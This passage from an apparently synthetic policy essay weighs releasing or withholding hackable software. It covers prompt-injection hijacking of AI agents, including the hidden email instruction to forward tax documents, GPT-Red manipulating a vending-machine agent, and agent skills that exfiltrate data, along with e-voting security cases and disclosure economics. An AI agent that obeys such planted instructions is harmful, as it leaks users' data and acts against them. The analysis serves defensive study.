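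Even a much lower rate could produce many victims because, as Anthropic points out, one hidden instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. If a million agents read it and one in 1,000 obeyed, the attacker would control 1,000 agents without having to choose targets.

Real attackers have some disadvantages compared with the competition's participants, who could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, but a more skilled attacker could do better with the same information. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to carry out prompt injections. In a copy of the competition, GPT-Red hijacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the tasks, compared with 13% for human testers.

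GPT-Red also succeeded against a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its other models and keeps it inside the company so that attackers cannot use it. This is the strictest form of withholding, and the public loses little by it because the other models still become more resistant to attacks through the training.

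Such training does not protect equally against every attacker. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol gave way to only 0.05% of the attacks that GPT-Red made in the user's own messages. It still failed against 3.1% of single attempts in Gray Swan's test, where the attacks were in outside material, though the two kinds of attack are not strictly comparable. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times. The number of attacks a developer has trained on is therefore poor evidence that a program is safe to release, and a test with attacks from outsiders is better.

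Buyers often lack published results from hijacking tests. VentureBeat compared what developers had published by spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported hijacking tests in four settings, OpenAI in one and Google in none. OpenAI has since published more, including the results for 15 attempts.

### Whether anyone expects a solution

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Developers became more confident the following summer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, agreed that developers were getting much better at blocking specific attacks, but maintained that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible.

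Both views fit the evidence. The measured rates have fallen steeply, but every defense so far only makes a successful attack less likely, and none gives the guarantee that a parameterised query does. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-Red kept finding new kinds of attack as its training grew. A developer that waits for a complete fix before releasing an agent may wait forever, so it needs a release condition it can meet.

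### Withholding a combination of powers

One such condition is a limit on what the agent can do. To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs it to be able to read material from strangers, reach private data and send data out. Willison calls this combination of powers the "lethal trifecta". Under Meta's similar "Rule of Two", an agent should have no more than two of the three powers unless a person supervises it, though the third power covers making changes as well as sending data. Under either rule, a developer can release the product and withhold only the combination.

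Consider an assistant that reads all of a user's email, can search old messages and attachments, and sends replies on its own. It has all three powers. A stranger could send it an email with a hidden instruction to forward the user's tax documents. Taking away any one of the powers would stop this attack, but each choice has a different cost:

| Power withheld | What the assistant can still do | What an attacker might still achieve |
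|---|---|---|
| Reading mail from strangers | Search old mail and answer colleagues | Reach the assistant through a colleague's stolen account or a forwarded message |
| Seeing the rest of the mailbox | Answer each message on its own | Cause a false or embarrassing reply |
| Sending anything out | Sort mail and write drafts for the user to send | Distort a summary or a draft |

Withholding the ability to send data is probably best for most people, since the assistant can still do most of the reading and writing. The limit has to cover every way data can leave, including opening web addresses, because a request to an attacker's website can carry data. It also has to be enforced in ordinary code, because an instruction telling the model not to send anything is part of the same input as the attacker's text, which could override it.

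A developer can also make the limit depend on the task. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista: when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The assistant could then search the whole mailbox when the user asks it a question, but would lose that access when it opened a stranger's message, because the stranger has no right to read files such as the user's tax documents.

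In the decision rule, this remedy lowers d, the damage from a successful attack, but not s, the chance that safeguards fail. It is more dependable than training because it still works when the model follows the attacker's instructions. But a rule designed to stop data theft will not stop all harm. The vending machine agent lost money and cancelled an order without leaking any data, so Meta was right to count the power to make changes as a risk too.

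Asking the user to approve each risky action is a weaker version of the same idea. It keeps the agent useful, but a user who has approved 50 harmless requests may not read the next one carefully. Approval is best kept for a few actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as paying a new recipient.

Users can also restore a missing capability by installing an add-on, such as an "agent skill", which is a package of instructions for an agent. Ox Security, which sells protection against such attacks, examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 44% of the agent skills the company flagged as suspicious contained instructions directing agents to send data out. The figure doesn't show how common such skills are overall, since it covers only those already flagged. But it does mean that a developer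 has to apply its limits to the whole system, including add-ons.

### Microsoft Recall and the AI browsers

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for new Windows computers that would save screenshots every few seconds so that the owner could search for anything they had seen. Before the planned launch, researchers showed that an intruder on the computer could easily read the screenshots. Microsoft withdrew the feature, rebuilt it with an encrypted store that opens only after the owner proves their identity, and released it in 2025.

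Delaying Recall worked well because engineers already knew how to encrypt the files and lock them behind a sign-in, and Microsoft needed time to do it. The rebuilt feature is also off until the owner turns it on.

Developers of AI browsers had no such fix to wait for. OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reports that security researchers soon showed how a few words hidden in a shared document could manipulate its agent. Brave, which makes a competing browser, had already disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, and warned that all such browsers were vulnerable. In December, OpenAI acknowledged that Atlas's agent "expands the security threat surface". The company kept Atlas available and updated it after OpenAI's own program for attacking the agent found a new class of attacks.

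Anthropic released its Claude extension for the Chrome browser more gradually. It began with a research preview and delayed the wider launch until it had added safeguards. For the model Claude Sonnet 4, these cut the success rate of attacks from 10.7% to 2.0%, though they did not guarantee that every attack would fail.

The availability of a rival product is a weaker reason to release an agent than to release a hacking tool. A criminal who can't get one hacking model can switch to another, but can't choose which browser a victim uses. If OpenAI had withheld Atlas, its would-be users would have been safer, except those who installed Comet instead.

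#### Who bears the risk

Most of the risk from Recall as first planned would have fallen on the computer's owner and on anyone whose messages or photographs appeared on the owner's screen. Microsoft fixed the flaw before most customers had the feature, so the company bore a good part of the burden of the repair, in delay and embarrassment.

OpenAI left more of the job of preventing attacks to Atlas's users. It advised them to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, to check its requests for confirmation, and to avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed." This is good advice, but people who follow it give up much of what makes an agent attractive. It also depends on ordinary users judging a danger that attackers take care to hide.

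Nine months later, OpenAI prepared to launch agents for almost exactly that kind of broad request. Its "dots" run continuously and handle work across email, text messages and Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI tested them with 16,600 malicious emails in bulk and 2,638 attempts by an attacker that learned from each failure. None succeeded, but human testers found weaknesses. OpenAI tightened the rules on when dots must ask for confirmation, which fixed the problems in the situations it retested. It was still working on "known vulnerabilities" when it judged the launch acceptable. Its reasons were that attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, were hard to repeat, and depended on very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

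That argument is reasonable for opportunists but weaker for a spy or a well-funded criminal with a particular victim in mind, because such attackers normally prepare. OpenAI could have launched dots with fewer powers for likely targets, such as company executives and officials, and offered the full version to people with less to lose.

A hijacked AI system can harm people who never chose to use it. For example, a hijacked email assistant can leak letters from its user's clients or patients, who may not know that an AI system reads them. Product security laws can make a developer liable for some of this harm. Without them, a developer that counts only its own customers' losses will underestimate the harm and release too much.

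## Earlier software kept from use because it could be hacked

Governments kept finished software out of use for fear of hackers long before AI developers did. Many of the best-documented cases are internet voting systems, which officials often built for soldiers and citizens abroad whose postal ballots might arrive late.

Elections are harder to protect than most things people do online. *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012) compares them with banking. A bank records every transaction, so customers can spot fraud and the bank can often reverse it. An election office cannot keep such detailed records without revealing how each person voted, so it may never notice that someone has changed the votes, and it may be unable to recover the originals.

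### The Pentagon's SERVE project

In December 2001, the US Congress told the Defense Department to try out electronic voting for absent military personnel. The department built the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment, or SERVE, a $22 million project according to the Los Angeles Times' *Web Voting Program Scrapped*. Up to 100,000 people from seven states were to use it in the 2004 elections, on almost any Windows computer with an internet connection.

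The department asked ten outside experts to review the project's security. After two meetings, four of them published *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004), which called for an end to the project. They did not try to break in, but based their argument on the system's design. They argued that people would vote on home computers that might already be infected, over a network that attackers in any country could reach, and that no change to SERVE itself could fix either problem. They also looked for a less convenient version that would be safe, but found none that still used the internet and ordinary PCs.

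The four also warned that a trial with no visible trouble would prove little, because a well-hidden attack could change the result without anyone noticing. An apparent success would also encourage officials to expand the system, which would make it a more tempting target and give attackers more time to prepare. Hidden attacks are a concern with AI agents too, since a user may see no sign that an agent has been hijacked.

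CBS News' *Pentagon Votes 'No' On E-Balloting* reports that the Pentagon at first felt confident enough to go ahead. But on 30 January 2004, ten days after the date of the critique, Deputy Secretary Paul Wolfowitz decided not to use SERVE, citing the "inability to assure legitimacy of votes". The department's later account, *Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment*, attributes the decision to a different concern, that the public dispute could undermine confidence in the system. Better security would have addressed Wolfowitz's stated concern, but the department could have protected public confidence only with evidence that outsiders believed.

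SERVE was nearly complete by then, but the department stopped work before independent testers had certified it. Nobody had broken into SERVE or shown that it was safe. Wolfowitz said he would reconsider only if the system's supporters could ensure the integrity of the results, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon scraps plan for online voting in 2004 elections* (2004).

The drawback of the decision was that people had to rely on voting by mail. In the department's survey of service members who did not vote in 2000, 22% said they had never received a ballot, and 7% said it came too late to return. The department also complained that it was difficult to criticize SERVE without comparing its risks with those of postal voting. That is a fair point, and the decision rule requires the same comparison, because it counts only the damage attackers could not have done otherwise. But a single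 break-in at SERVE might have changed thousands of votes at once, whereas someone who tampers with postal votes has to get hold of many envelopes.

### Washington, D.C., and a test open to everyone

In autumn 2010, election officials in Washington, D.C., held a mock election on a system they meant to offer overseas voters that November, and invited the public to attack it. SERVE never had this kind of test. Within 48 hours, Wolchok and colleagues at the University of Michigan had almost complete control of the election server. They changed every vote and could see how nearly everyone had voted.

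The officials did not notice the attack for nearly two business days, even though the team had made the final page play the university's fight song. They then dropped the plan to let people return ballots online, but kept the safer option of letting overseas voters download a blank ballot and mail it back.

The system might easily have passed the test. The server's records showed only a handful of other attempts to hack it, all simple. Officials had announced the final start date three days in advance and left testers unsure of their legal protection, which may be why so few skilled people took part. They had also scheduled the test to end only three days before real voting began, so if the Michigan team had found something less dramatic, nobody would have had time to assess it properly.

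Dropping online return was the right decision, even though the break-in depended on a small mistake in one line of code that a programmer could have corrected in minutes. The team had found a separate way into the surrounding network, and similar mistakes could have been anywhere. It had also found real voters' login details on the test server, and the city could not have mailed out new ones before the election.

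### Swiss Post, held back and readmitted

A new Swiss voting system did well in an attack test but was still unfit for use. Swiss Post, the national postal company, published the system's code on 7 February 2019 because the government required it. It then invited hackers to attack the system from 25 February to 24 March. None of them got into the ballot box, and the 16 problems that the organizers accepted were minor.

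Researchers who read the code found a much worse flaw in the mathematical proofs that were supposed to expose any tampering with the votes. On 12 March they showed that the proofs were not conclusive, so tampering could go undetected. The Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) concludes that the system did not meet the legal requirements. According to Expatica, Swiss Post acknowledged that the error had already been identified in 2017. It was still in the code two years later, which suggests that publication did more to get it fixed than private knowledge had.

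Researchers then found a flaw in the check that lets voters confirm that the system recorded their vote correctly. This one also affected Swiss Post's older system, which four cantons (Swiss states) were already using. Swiss Post withdrew that system from the vote of 19 May. The Federal Chancellery (2019) had no indication that anyone had manipulated earlier votes, and it let six other cantons keep using Geneva's separate system, which did not have the flaw.

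Swiss Post's rebuilt online voting system returned to use in June 2023, after independent experts had examined it and its code had been public for about two years. The Federal Council (2023), Switzerland's government, licensed three cantons to use it until 2025, and each canton also needed separate permission for every vote. About 65,000 people, or 1.2% of the Swiss electorate, could vote online.

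A cap like this limits the damage even if the security fails completely. Suppose that people allowed to vote online turn out at the same rate as everyone else, all cast their votes online, and split evenly on a yes-or-no question. An attacker who controlled all their votes could make them unanimous, which would shift the overall margin by 1.2 percentage points and change only a very close result. The protection shrinks as more people are allowed to vote online. Blick's *Le vote électronique revient à Neuchâtel* puts the number eligible for the vote of 29 November 2026 at about 222,000, or 3.95% of the electorate. In that vote, the same attacker could shift the margin by about four points.

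Swiss Post still invites attacks on its e-voting system every year. In July 2026 it received 85 reports and confirmed six, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities*. The most serious could have made the server unavailable but would not have endangered votes already cast. The worst failure since 2023 came from human error rather than hacking. In March 2026 the canton of Basel-Stadt could not count 2,048 online votes because of mistakes in handling USB sticks, and it suspended its trials for the rest of the year, according to Swissinfo's *Kanton Luzern darf elektronisches Abstimmen testen*.

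### Estonia, which kept its system

Estonia has let its citizens vote online since 2005. In the local elections of October 2013, 133,808 people voted online, 21.2% of all voters. Four foreign researchers accredited as observers saw one employee working alone on updates that the rules required two people to do, and staff moving the official results on a personal USB stick that had been used before.

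The researchers later built a copy of the system in a laboratory and attacked it. In *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System*, Halderman, Hursti and colleagues (2014) report that they changed votes on voters' own computers without triggering the safeguards, and changed the totals by infecting the counting server. They advised Estonia to stop using the system. The electoral commission replied that it regularly updated the system and had held public test votes, according to *IT experts urge E-stonia to drop Internet voting* (2014). Estonia kept using the system, and by that November voters were casting more than 30% of ballots online.

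The Estonian evidence was weaker than Washington's in one respect, because the attacks worked on a copy of the system and its defenders could say that the real one had better protection. The Michigan team had taken over Washington's actual server. But far more was at stake in Estonia. By the same calculation as for Switzerland, an attacker who controlled every online vote in 2013 could have shifted the margin by about 21 points.

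The main difference was probably that Estonians were already using the system. Withdrawing it would have taken a popular service from a fifth of voters, many of whom took national pride in it. Washington and the Pentagon withheld their systems from people who had not yet voted online.

In October 2026, Estonia's electoral committee approved voting by phone for the March 2027 parliamentary election. The Supreme Court overturned the approval in November, although the apps were ready and officials had audited them. ERR News' *Estonia's top court overturns decision to allow mobile device voting in 2027* explains that voters would have had to get the apps from Google and Apple, which might alter them and which Estonia could not realistically hold to its election law. The court did not require proof that anyone would tamper with the apps. It found that phone voting would raise turnout only slightly,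 and that the committee had not shown that this benefit outweighed the risk. Voting by computer will continue, with paper as the backup if officials lose trust in the system.

### What decided these cases, and how much of it applies to AI

Outside experts influenced all of these decisions except Estonia's decision to keep its system. Some did so without breaking in. SERVE's critics studied the design, and Switzerland's studied the code. AI models are harder to check this way, because their behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read the way an expert reads code. Outsiders can review the ordinary software around a model, such as the limits on what an agent may send, but they have to test the model itself mostly by attacking it. The Swiss test shows how much a round of unsuccessful attacks can miss.

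Voters in each case could also still use paper, and holding back the new system made paper no less safe. Withholding an AI agent that outsiders could hijack usually leaves people no less safe either, because they can go on reading their own email. Withholding a model that is good at hacking is more likely to leave people less safe, because if a rival releases a similar model, attackers get stronger while defenders without access keep their old tools. Cancelling SERVE removed its risk entirely, because no rival could offer American soldiers another way to vote in the same election.

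Whether the harm from a hijacked AI agent can be undone depends on what the agent does. A bank may be able to reverse a payment, and a firm can restore a deleted file from a backup, but a hospital can't make stolen medical records private again. An agent that can cause only reversible harm is more like online banking than online voting, so its developer can reasonably tolerate some successful attacks.

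A cap on users, like Switzerland's cap on voters, would also limit hijacking, because if a product has 1,000 users, a hijacker can take over at most 1,000 agents. A cap would do much less against misuse, because one criminal among those users could use a strong hacking model against millions of people who don't use it.

In all these cases, somebody had the authority to say no, but that decision-maker did not always need to be independent. Washington's election board had been one of the keenest supporters of online voting, and it stopped because the evidence against it was overwhelming. Estonia's commission could dispute the evidence, and it kept the system it was responsible for. The Supreme Court, which had no system of its own to defend, stopped phone voting. An independent decision-maker therefore matters most when the evidence is open to argument, as it usually is for AI.

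### Laws that keep insecure products off the market

Several newer laws make security a condition of sale, so that nobody has to find a break-in before the authorities can act.

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took effect in March 2023. It applies to medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that wants to sell one must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the software components and a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the sale. The company must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA can refuse to accept an application that lacks this material, and since October 2023 it has been prepared to do so on that basis alone.

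UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity and to show, for each type of vehicle, that it has identified the risks and dealt with them. The EU applied the rule to new types in July 2022 and to all new cars in July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the gasoline Macan and most versions of its 718 sports car in the EU that year because it had designed their electronics before the rule existed. It kept selling them elsewhere, and Europeans who already owned one could keep driving it.

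The Macan was withdrawn from the European market because redesigning old models to meet the cybersecurity rule was not worth the expense. The rule applied whether or not anyone had hacked the car. A similar rule for AI could stop the sale of an agent whose developer had never studied the risk of hijacking, even if there were no known attacks on it. As with the cars, developers could still sell the same agent in countries without the rule.

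The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. Under the text adopted in 2024, makers must start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities on 11 September 2026, and the main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. One of these is that a product must go on sale with no known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning ones an attacker could effectively use under practical operating conditions.

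The act would probably cover an AI browser that people install on their computers. It may not cover a chatbot that people reach only through a website, because the act covers remote services mainly when an installed product or device needs them to work.

### Whether an AI agent can meet the European standard

Taken literally, the requirement would keep many AI agents off the market. Developers know that prompt injection has no complete fix, and attackers hijacked all 13 models in the public competition described earlier. If that general weakness counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, no developer could sell an agent that reads strangers' messages and can act on them.

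A developer might argue that a vulnerability is a specific flaw, whereas prompt injection is a general hazard, like the chance that an employee will fall for a fraudulent email. The developer would then have to deal only with particular attacks that it knows to work. Even that would be difficult, because training a model against an attack only makes the attack succeed less often, and the law does not specify how rarely an attack must succeed before the flaw no longer counts as exploitable.

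Under the narrow reading, companies also benefit from not looking for attacks. OpenAI keeps discovering new ones because it built a program to find them, and a less careful competitor with a more vulnerable product would know of fewer. The act partly addresses this by requiring makers to assess the risks and test their products regularly. For AI agents, regulators would also need to say how much testing is enough, for example by requiring a minimum number of attempted attacks by skilled outsiders.

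It makes more sense to judge the whole product than the model alone. The act supports this, since it ties the requirement to an assessment of the product's risks. If ordinary code prevents an email assistant from sending anything out, a regulator could reasonably decide that the product has no exploitable vulnerability that matters, even though the model inside it does.

An agent that can also send data out would find it much harder to meet such standards. OpenAI justified launching its "dots" with known vulnerabilities by arguing that attacks usually took a lot of preparation. That argument might satisfy a standard of reasonable assurance like the one for medical devices, but it would be hard to reconcile with a ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities.

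Swiss law offers a more achievable standard for such agents. It requires a voting system in which officials can detect tampering and respond, rather than one that nobody can break into. The developer of an AI agent cannot offer mathematical proofs of this kind, but it can keep a record of everything the agent does that the agent cannot alter, and delay risky actions long enough for someone to cancel them. These measures would make the agent more like online banking, where fraud happens but people can often find and reverse it.

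All these laws protect a product and the people who depend on it from attackers, so they cover hijacking but hardly address misuse. A model that writes exploits for a criminal may have no vulnerability of its own. It could meet every security requirement for a car or a pacemaker and still help someone break into both.

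## Earlier security tools and flaws kept secret

Long before AI models could hack, security researchers argued about whether to publish tools and knowledge that attackers could use. In several of these disputes, both sides made predictions that later events tested.

### SATAN

In early 1995 two security experts, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, prepared to give away a program called SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. It could scan any computer on the internet, list that computer's security holes, and explain how to fix them. It looked like a web browser, so people with little training could use it.

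Many of their colleagues were appalled. Mike Higgins, who helped run an international forum of computer emergency teams, compared the release to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer World Expects Devil of a Time With Satan Program* (1995). He and others asked Farmer to limit access to a small number of responsible people. Farmer refused. He expected that "a great number of systems will get hammered", and thought nothing else would make administrators repair holes they had ignored for years. Limiting access might have come too late anyway, because the hacker Kevin Mitnick had already stolen an early copy.

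Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over the plan. Donn Parker, a veteran security consultant, predicted that the internet would be "completely wrecked in a sea of information anarchy". The program came out on 5 April, and people downloaded it more than 10,000 times within a few weeks, according to Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026). A month after the release, Parker conceded that his prediction had not come true, but thought it eventually would.

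The prediction did not come true later either, as far as the records show. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that collected reports of security incidents, counted 1,334 in 1993 and 2,341 in 1994, a rise of 75%. In 1995, the year SATAN was released, it counted 2,412, only 3% more. Redmond Magazine (2001) gives 2,573 for 1996 and 2,134 for 1997. These counts are good evidence that SATAN did not wreck the internet, but weak evidence that it did no harm. A single incident could involve thousands of sites, and CERT thought its count had slowed partly because victims were reporting to other teams or dealing with repeat attacks themselves.

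SATAN was also milder than the warnings suggested, since it recognized only well-known problems and did not exploit them. In *What SATAN Is* (1995), Farmer and Venema pointed out that intruders already had much more capable tools. The two men had such tools as well but chose not to release them, even though they were the most famous advocates of open release.

CERT also warned defenders two days before the release. Its advisory, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), listed the holes the program looked for and told administrators where to find the remedies. CERT agreed that the holes were not new but said that an easy-to-use, widely available tool would still increase the threat to anyone who had not closed them. Skilled intruders gained almost nothing from SATAN, so r in the decision rule was close to zero for them and higher for beginners.

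Farmer's own prediction was not much more accurate than Parker's. In late 1996 he scanned about 2,200 computers, most of them running the websites of banks, newspapers, federal agencies and other prominent organizations, and published the results as *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (1996). Of the 1,734 prominent machines, 65% had significant holes, and nearly half of those were open to anyone who could type a few simple commands, according to the survey's *Conclusions and Recommendations*. Of 469 randomly chosen machines, 33% had significant holes. Farmer did not present the survey as rigorous, and nobody had done a similar one before SATAN, so it can't show whether SATAN had helped a little. But 20 months after he released SATAN, a free tool for finding well-known holes, most of the prominent sites still had some.

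Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past panics over technology, ran an article comparing the fear of SATAN with the fear of Claude Mythos Preview. A free-speech group sponsored the article. The comparison is fair as a warning about predictions of disaster, but it is a poor guide to what Mythos Preview would have done, because that model finds unknown flaws and builds exploits for them. A model that checks a company's computers for missing patches would be more like SATAN, and few people would want to withhold it.

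### How long to keep a flaw secret

SATAN revealed no new flaws. Deciding whether to publish is harder for someone who finds a flaw that nobody else seems to know about. Some researchers favor full disclosure, which means publishing all the details immediately. They argue that attackers may already know the flaw, that users can protect themselves only if they hear about it, and that software makers ignore private warnings. The error that Swiss Post left in its voting system for two years somewhat supports the last point.

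Full disclosure also tells every attacker about the flaw on the same day, when there is no patch and most users have no other way to protect themselves. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise. Its deadline, usually 90 days according to CyberScoop, keeps the maker from putting off a patch forever.

Three economists, Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, worked out how long the deadline should be in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a planner acting for the public chooses T, the time until publication. The software maker then chooses τ, the time it takes to release a patch. A faster patch costs the maker more to produce, while a slower one leaves users exposed for longer. In simplified form, the maker picks τ to minimize

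C(τ) + λL(τ, T)

where C is the cost of making the patch, L is what users lose to attackers, and λ is the share of those losses that falls on the maker, for example through lost customers. The planner wants to minimize the full cost to everyone, which is

C(τ) + L(τ, T)

Since λ is usually less than one, the maker cares too little about users' losses and takes too long to patch the flaw. The planner can't write the patch, but can get the maker to finish it sooner by shortening the deadline for publication. Losses rise steeply if the flaw is published before it is patched, and the maker bears some of them.

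An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a patch ready in t days costs the maker $9 million divided by t, so a 30-day patch costs $300,000. While the flaw is secret, users lose an average of $10,000 a day, because some attackers may have found it. Once the flaw is public, they lose $1 million a day until it is patched. The maker bears one-ninth of these losses, and everyone installs the patch immediately.

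| Policy | Patch ready | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Day 9 | $1 million | $9 million | $10 million |
| Publish after 30 days | Day 30 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Keep the secret until the maker is ready | Day 90 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $1 million |

Publishing a security flaw immediately gets it patched fastest, but it is by far the worst policy. Waiting for the software's maker to release a patch is much better, and giving the maker a firm deadline before publishing is better still.

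Arora and his colleagues also found that giving the maker more time does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off a feature, the planner should shorten the deadline, though this can leave other users worse off.

The best deadline depends heavily on how fast attackers find the flaw for themselves. If losses during the secret period were $40,000 a day instead of $10,000, the best deadline in the example would fall from 30 days to 15.

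### How often two people find the same flaw

Intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret for years so they can use them to spy. Keeping a flaw secret does little harm if nobody else is likely to find it. In March 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the US military, published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They had obtained data on 207 zero-day exploits from a private group whose work resembled that of a government agency.

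The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter stayed secret for less than 18 months and another quarter for a decade or longer, and that severe flaws did not become public any sooner than minor ones. According to CyberScoop, the chance that someone else would find and publish a given flaw was 0.87% within 90 days and 5.7% within a year.

A few months later, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), a Harvard group, reported a higher rate in *Taking Stock*. They counted how many reported flaws in widely used software had more than one finder. In their revised version, the rate was 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android phone system.

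The two studies counted different kinds of flaws. RAND's group had chosen flaws good enough to build exploits for, which are probably harder to find than the average bug. The Harvard data came from software makers that receive many reports, often from people who are paid for them and search the same few products with similar tools. The rate of duplicates also varies a lot between products. The slides for a joint talk by the two teams, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, list duplicates for 81 of 473 flaws in Firefox but only 2 of 85 in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic.

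Neither study measured how often a hostile group finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret, which is what matters most to a government or an AI developer. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's figures, which cover only flaws that became public. The true rate of rediscovery for flaws like RAND's must therefore be at least somewhat higher than 5.7% a year.

Even at RAND's low rate, an agency that keeps 50 flaws secret should expect other people to find about three of them each year. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that other people find at least one that year is about 95%.

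AI probably makes these rates out of date. RAND's long lifetimes reflect how hard the flaws were for people to find, and Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD that people had missed for 27 years. If thousands of customers run the same model on the same code, many of them will find the same flaws, perhaps in the same week. Rediscoveries already clustered to some extent before AI. For Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% came within a month of the first report. One likely reason is that several people start searching at once when a new tool or piece of code appears, and the release of a strong model would have the same effect on a far larger scale.

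*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a later economic model, concludes that a software maker should disclose flaws only when hackers can search for new ones cheaply. Otherwise, disclosure reveals flaws that would have been too expensive for them to find. AI makes searching cheaper, so a maker loses less by disclosing a flaw, which strengthens the case for short disclosure deadlines.

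### A secret with a deadline and a secret without one

In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky discovered a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as a bank's web address into the numbers computers use to find each other. An attacker could feed a DNS server false answers, so people who typed the bank's correct address would end up on the attacker's copy of the site. The flaw was in the system's design, so it affected products from many companies.

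Kaminsky told a small group of engineers about the flaw, and they met in secret at Microsoft's headquarters in March. They agreed on a repair, and on 8 July the main makers of DNS software released their patches together. The repair revealed little about the flaw. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about it in public until he explained it at a conference in August, so that administrators would have about 30 days to install the patches.

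The details of the DNS flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in 2008 stayed secret for 13 days after he announced it. On 21 July another researcher published a good guess at how it worked, and a security firm that knew the details briefly posted them by mistake. Working exploits appeared within days, and by the end of the month attackers had redirected some internet users in Texas to a fake Google page.

Secrecy still achieved most of its purpose. Competing companies kept the flaw secret for months while nobody had a patch, and the details leaked only after the patches were out. The patches made it much harder to get the false answers accepted, but did not completely fix the flaw. Defenders accepted this partial protection because redesigning the whole system would have taken years. They accept similarly partial protection from safeguards on AI models.

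The US National Security Agency (NSA) had no such plan when it kept secret a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The agency reportedly used its exploit for the flaw, called EternalBlue, for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and on 12 May someone used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment.

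WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts. The patch had been available for 59 days, but many organizations had not installed it. In June, attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, which did more damage.

RAND's rediscovery rate would not have predicted this, because the attackers could use the NSA's finished exploit and did not need to find the flaw themselves. Anyone deciding whether to keep a flaw secret has to consider the chance of theft as well as the chance of rediscovery. Theft can be worse, since the thief gets working code and may get everything else in the same store. An AI developer that withholds a model faces the same risk, because the model's weights could be stolen.

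The share of flaws an agency discloses is also a poor guide to the harm it may cause. The slides for the joint talk include a claim that the US government disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it reviewed. Even if that is accurate, the government presumably kept the flaws that were most useful for breaking into computers, and just one of those made WannaCry possible.

Keeping the flaw secret also had benefits, which outsiders cannot measure because the intelligence the NSA gathered is secret. But the agency could have kept using the flaw for a limited time and then told Microsoft. Kaminsky's group had a repair to work on and a date for publication, while the NSA had neither until the theft forced it to act.

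### GPT-2 and "responsible disclosure"

In February 2019 OpenAI applied the language of this dispute to an AI model, GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of believable text. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI feared that people would use the model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as fake news and fake product reviews. OpenAI called its plan an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure, and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

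OpenAI released a small version with 124 million weights that month, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model with 1.5 billion in November. It paused between versions to allow time to study the risks and benefits of each size, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

By August, OpenAI had learned that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell University study judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. It had also learned that software could detect GPT-2's text with accuracy in the low to mid-90% range, but it thought a working system would need 99.9% or more. False alarms are the problem, as with misuse classifiers. If 1% of articles are fake, a detector that is right 95% of the time will flag about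 five real articles for every fake it catches.

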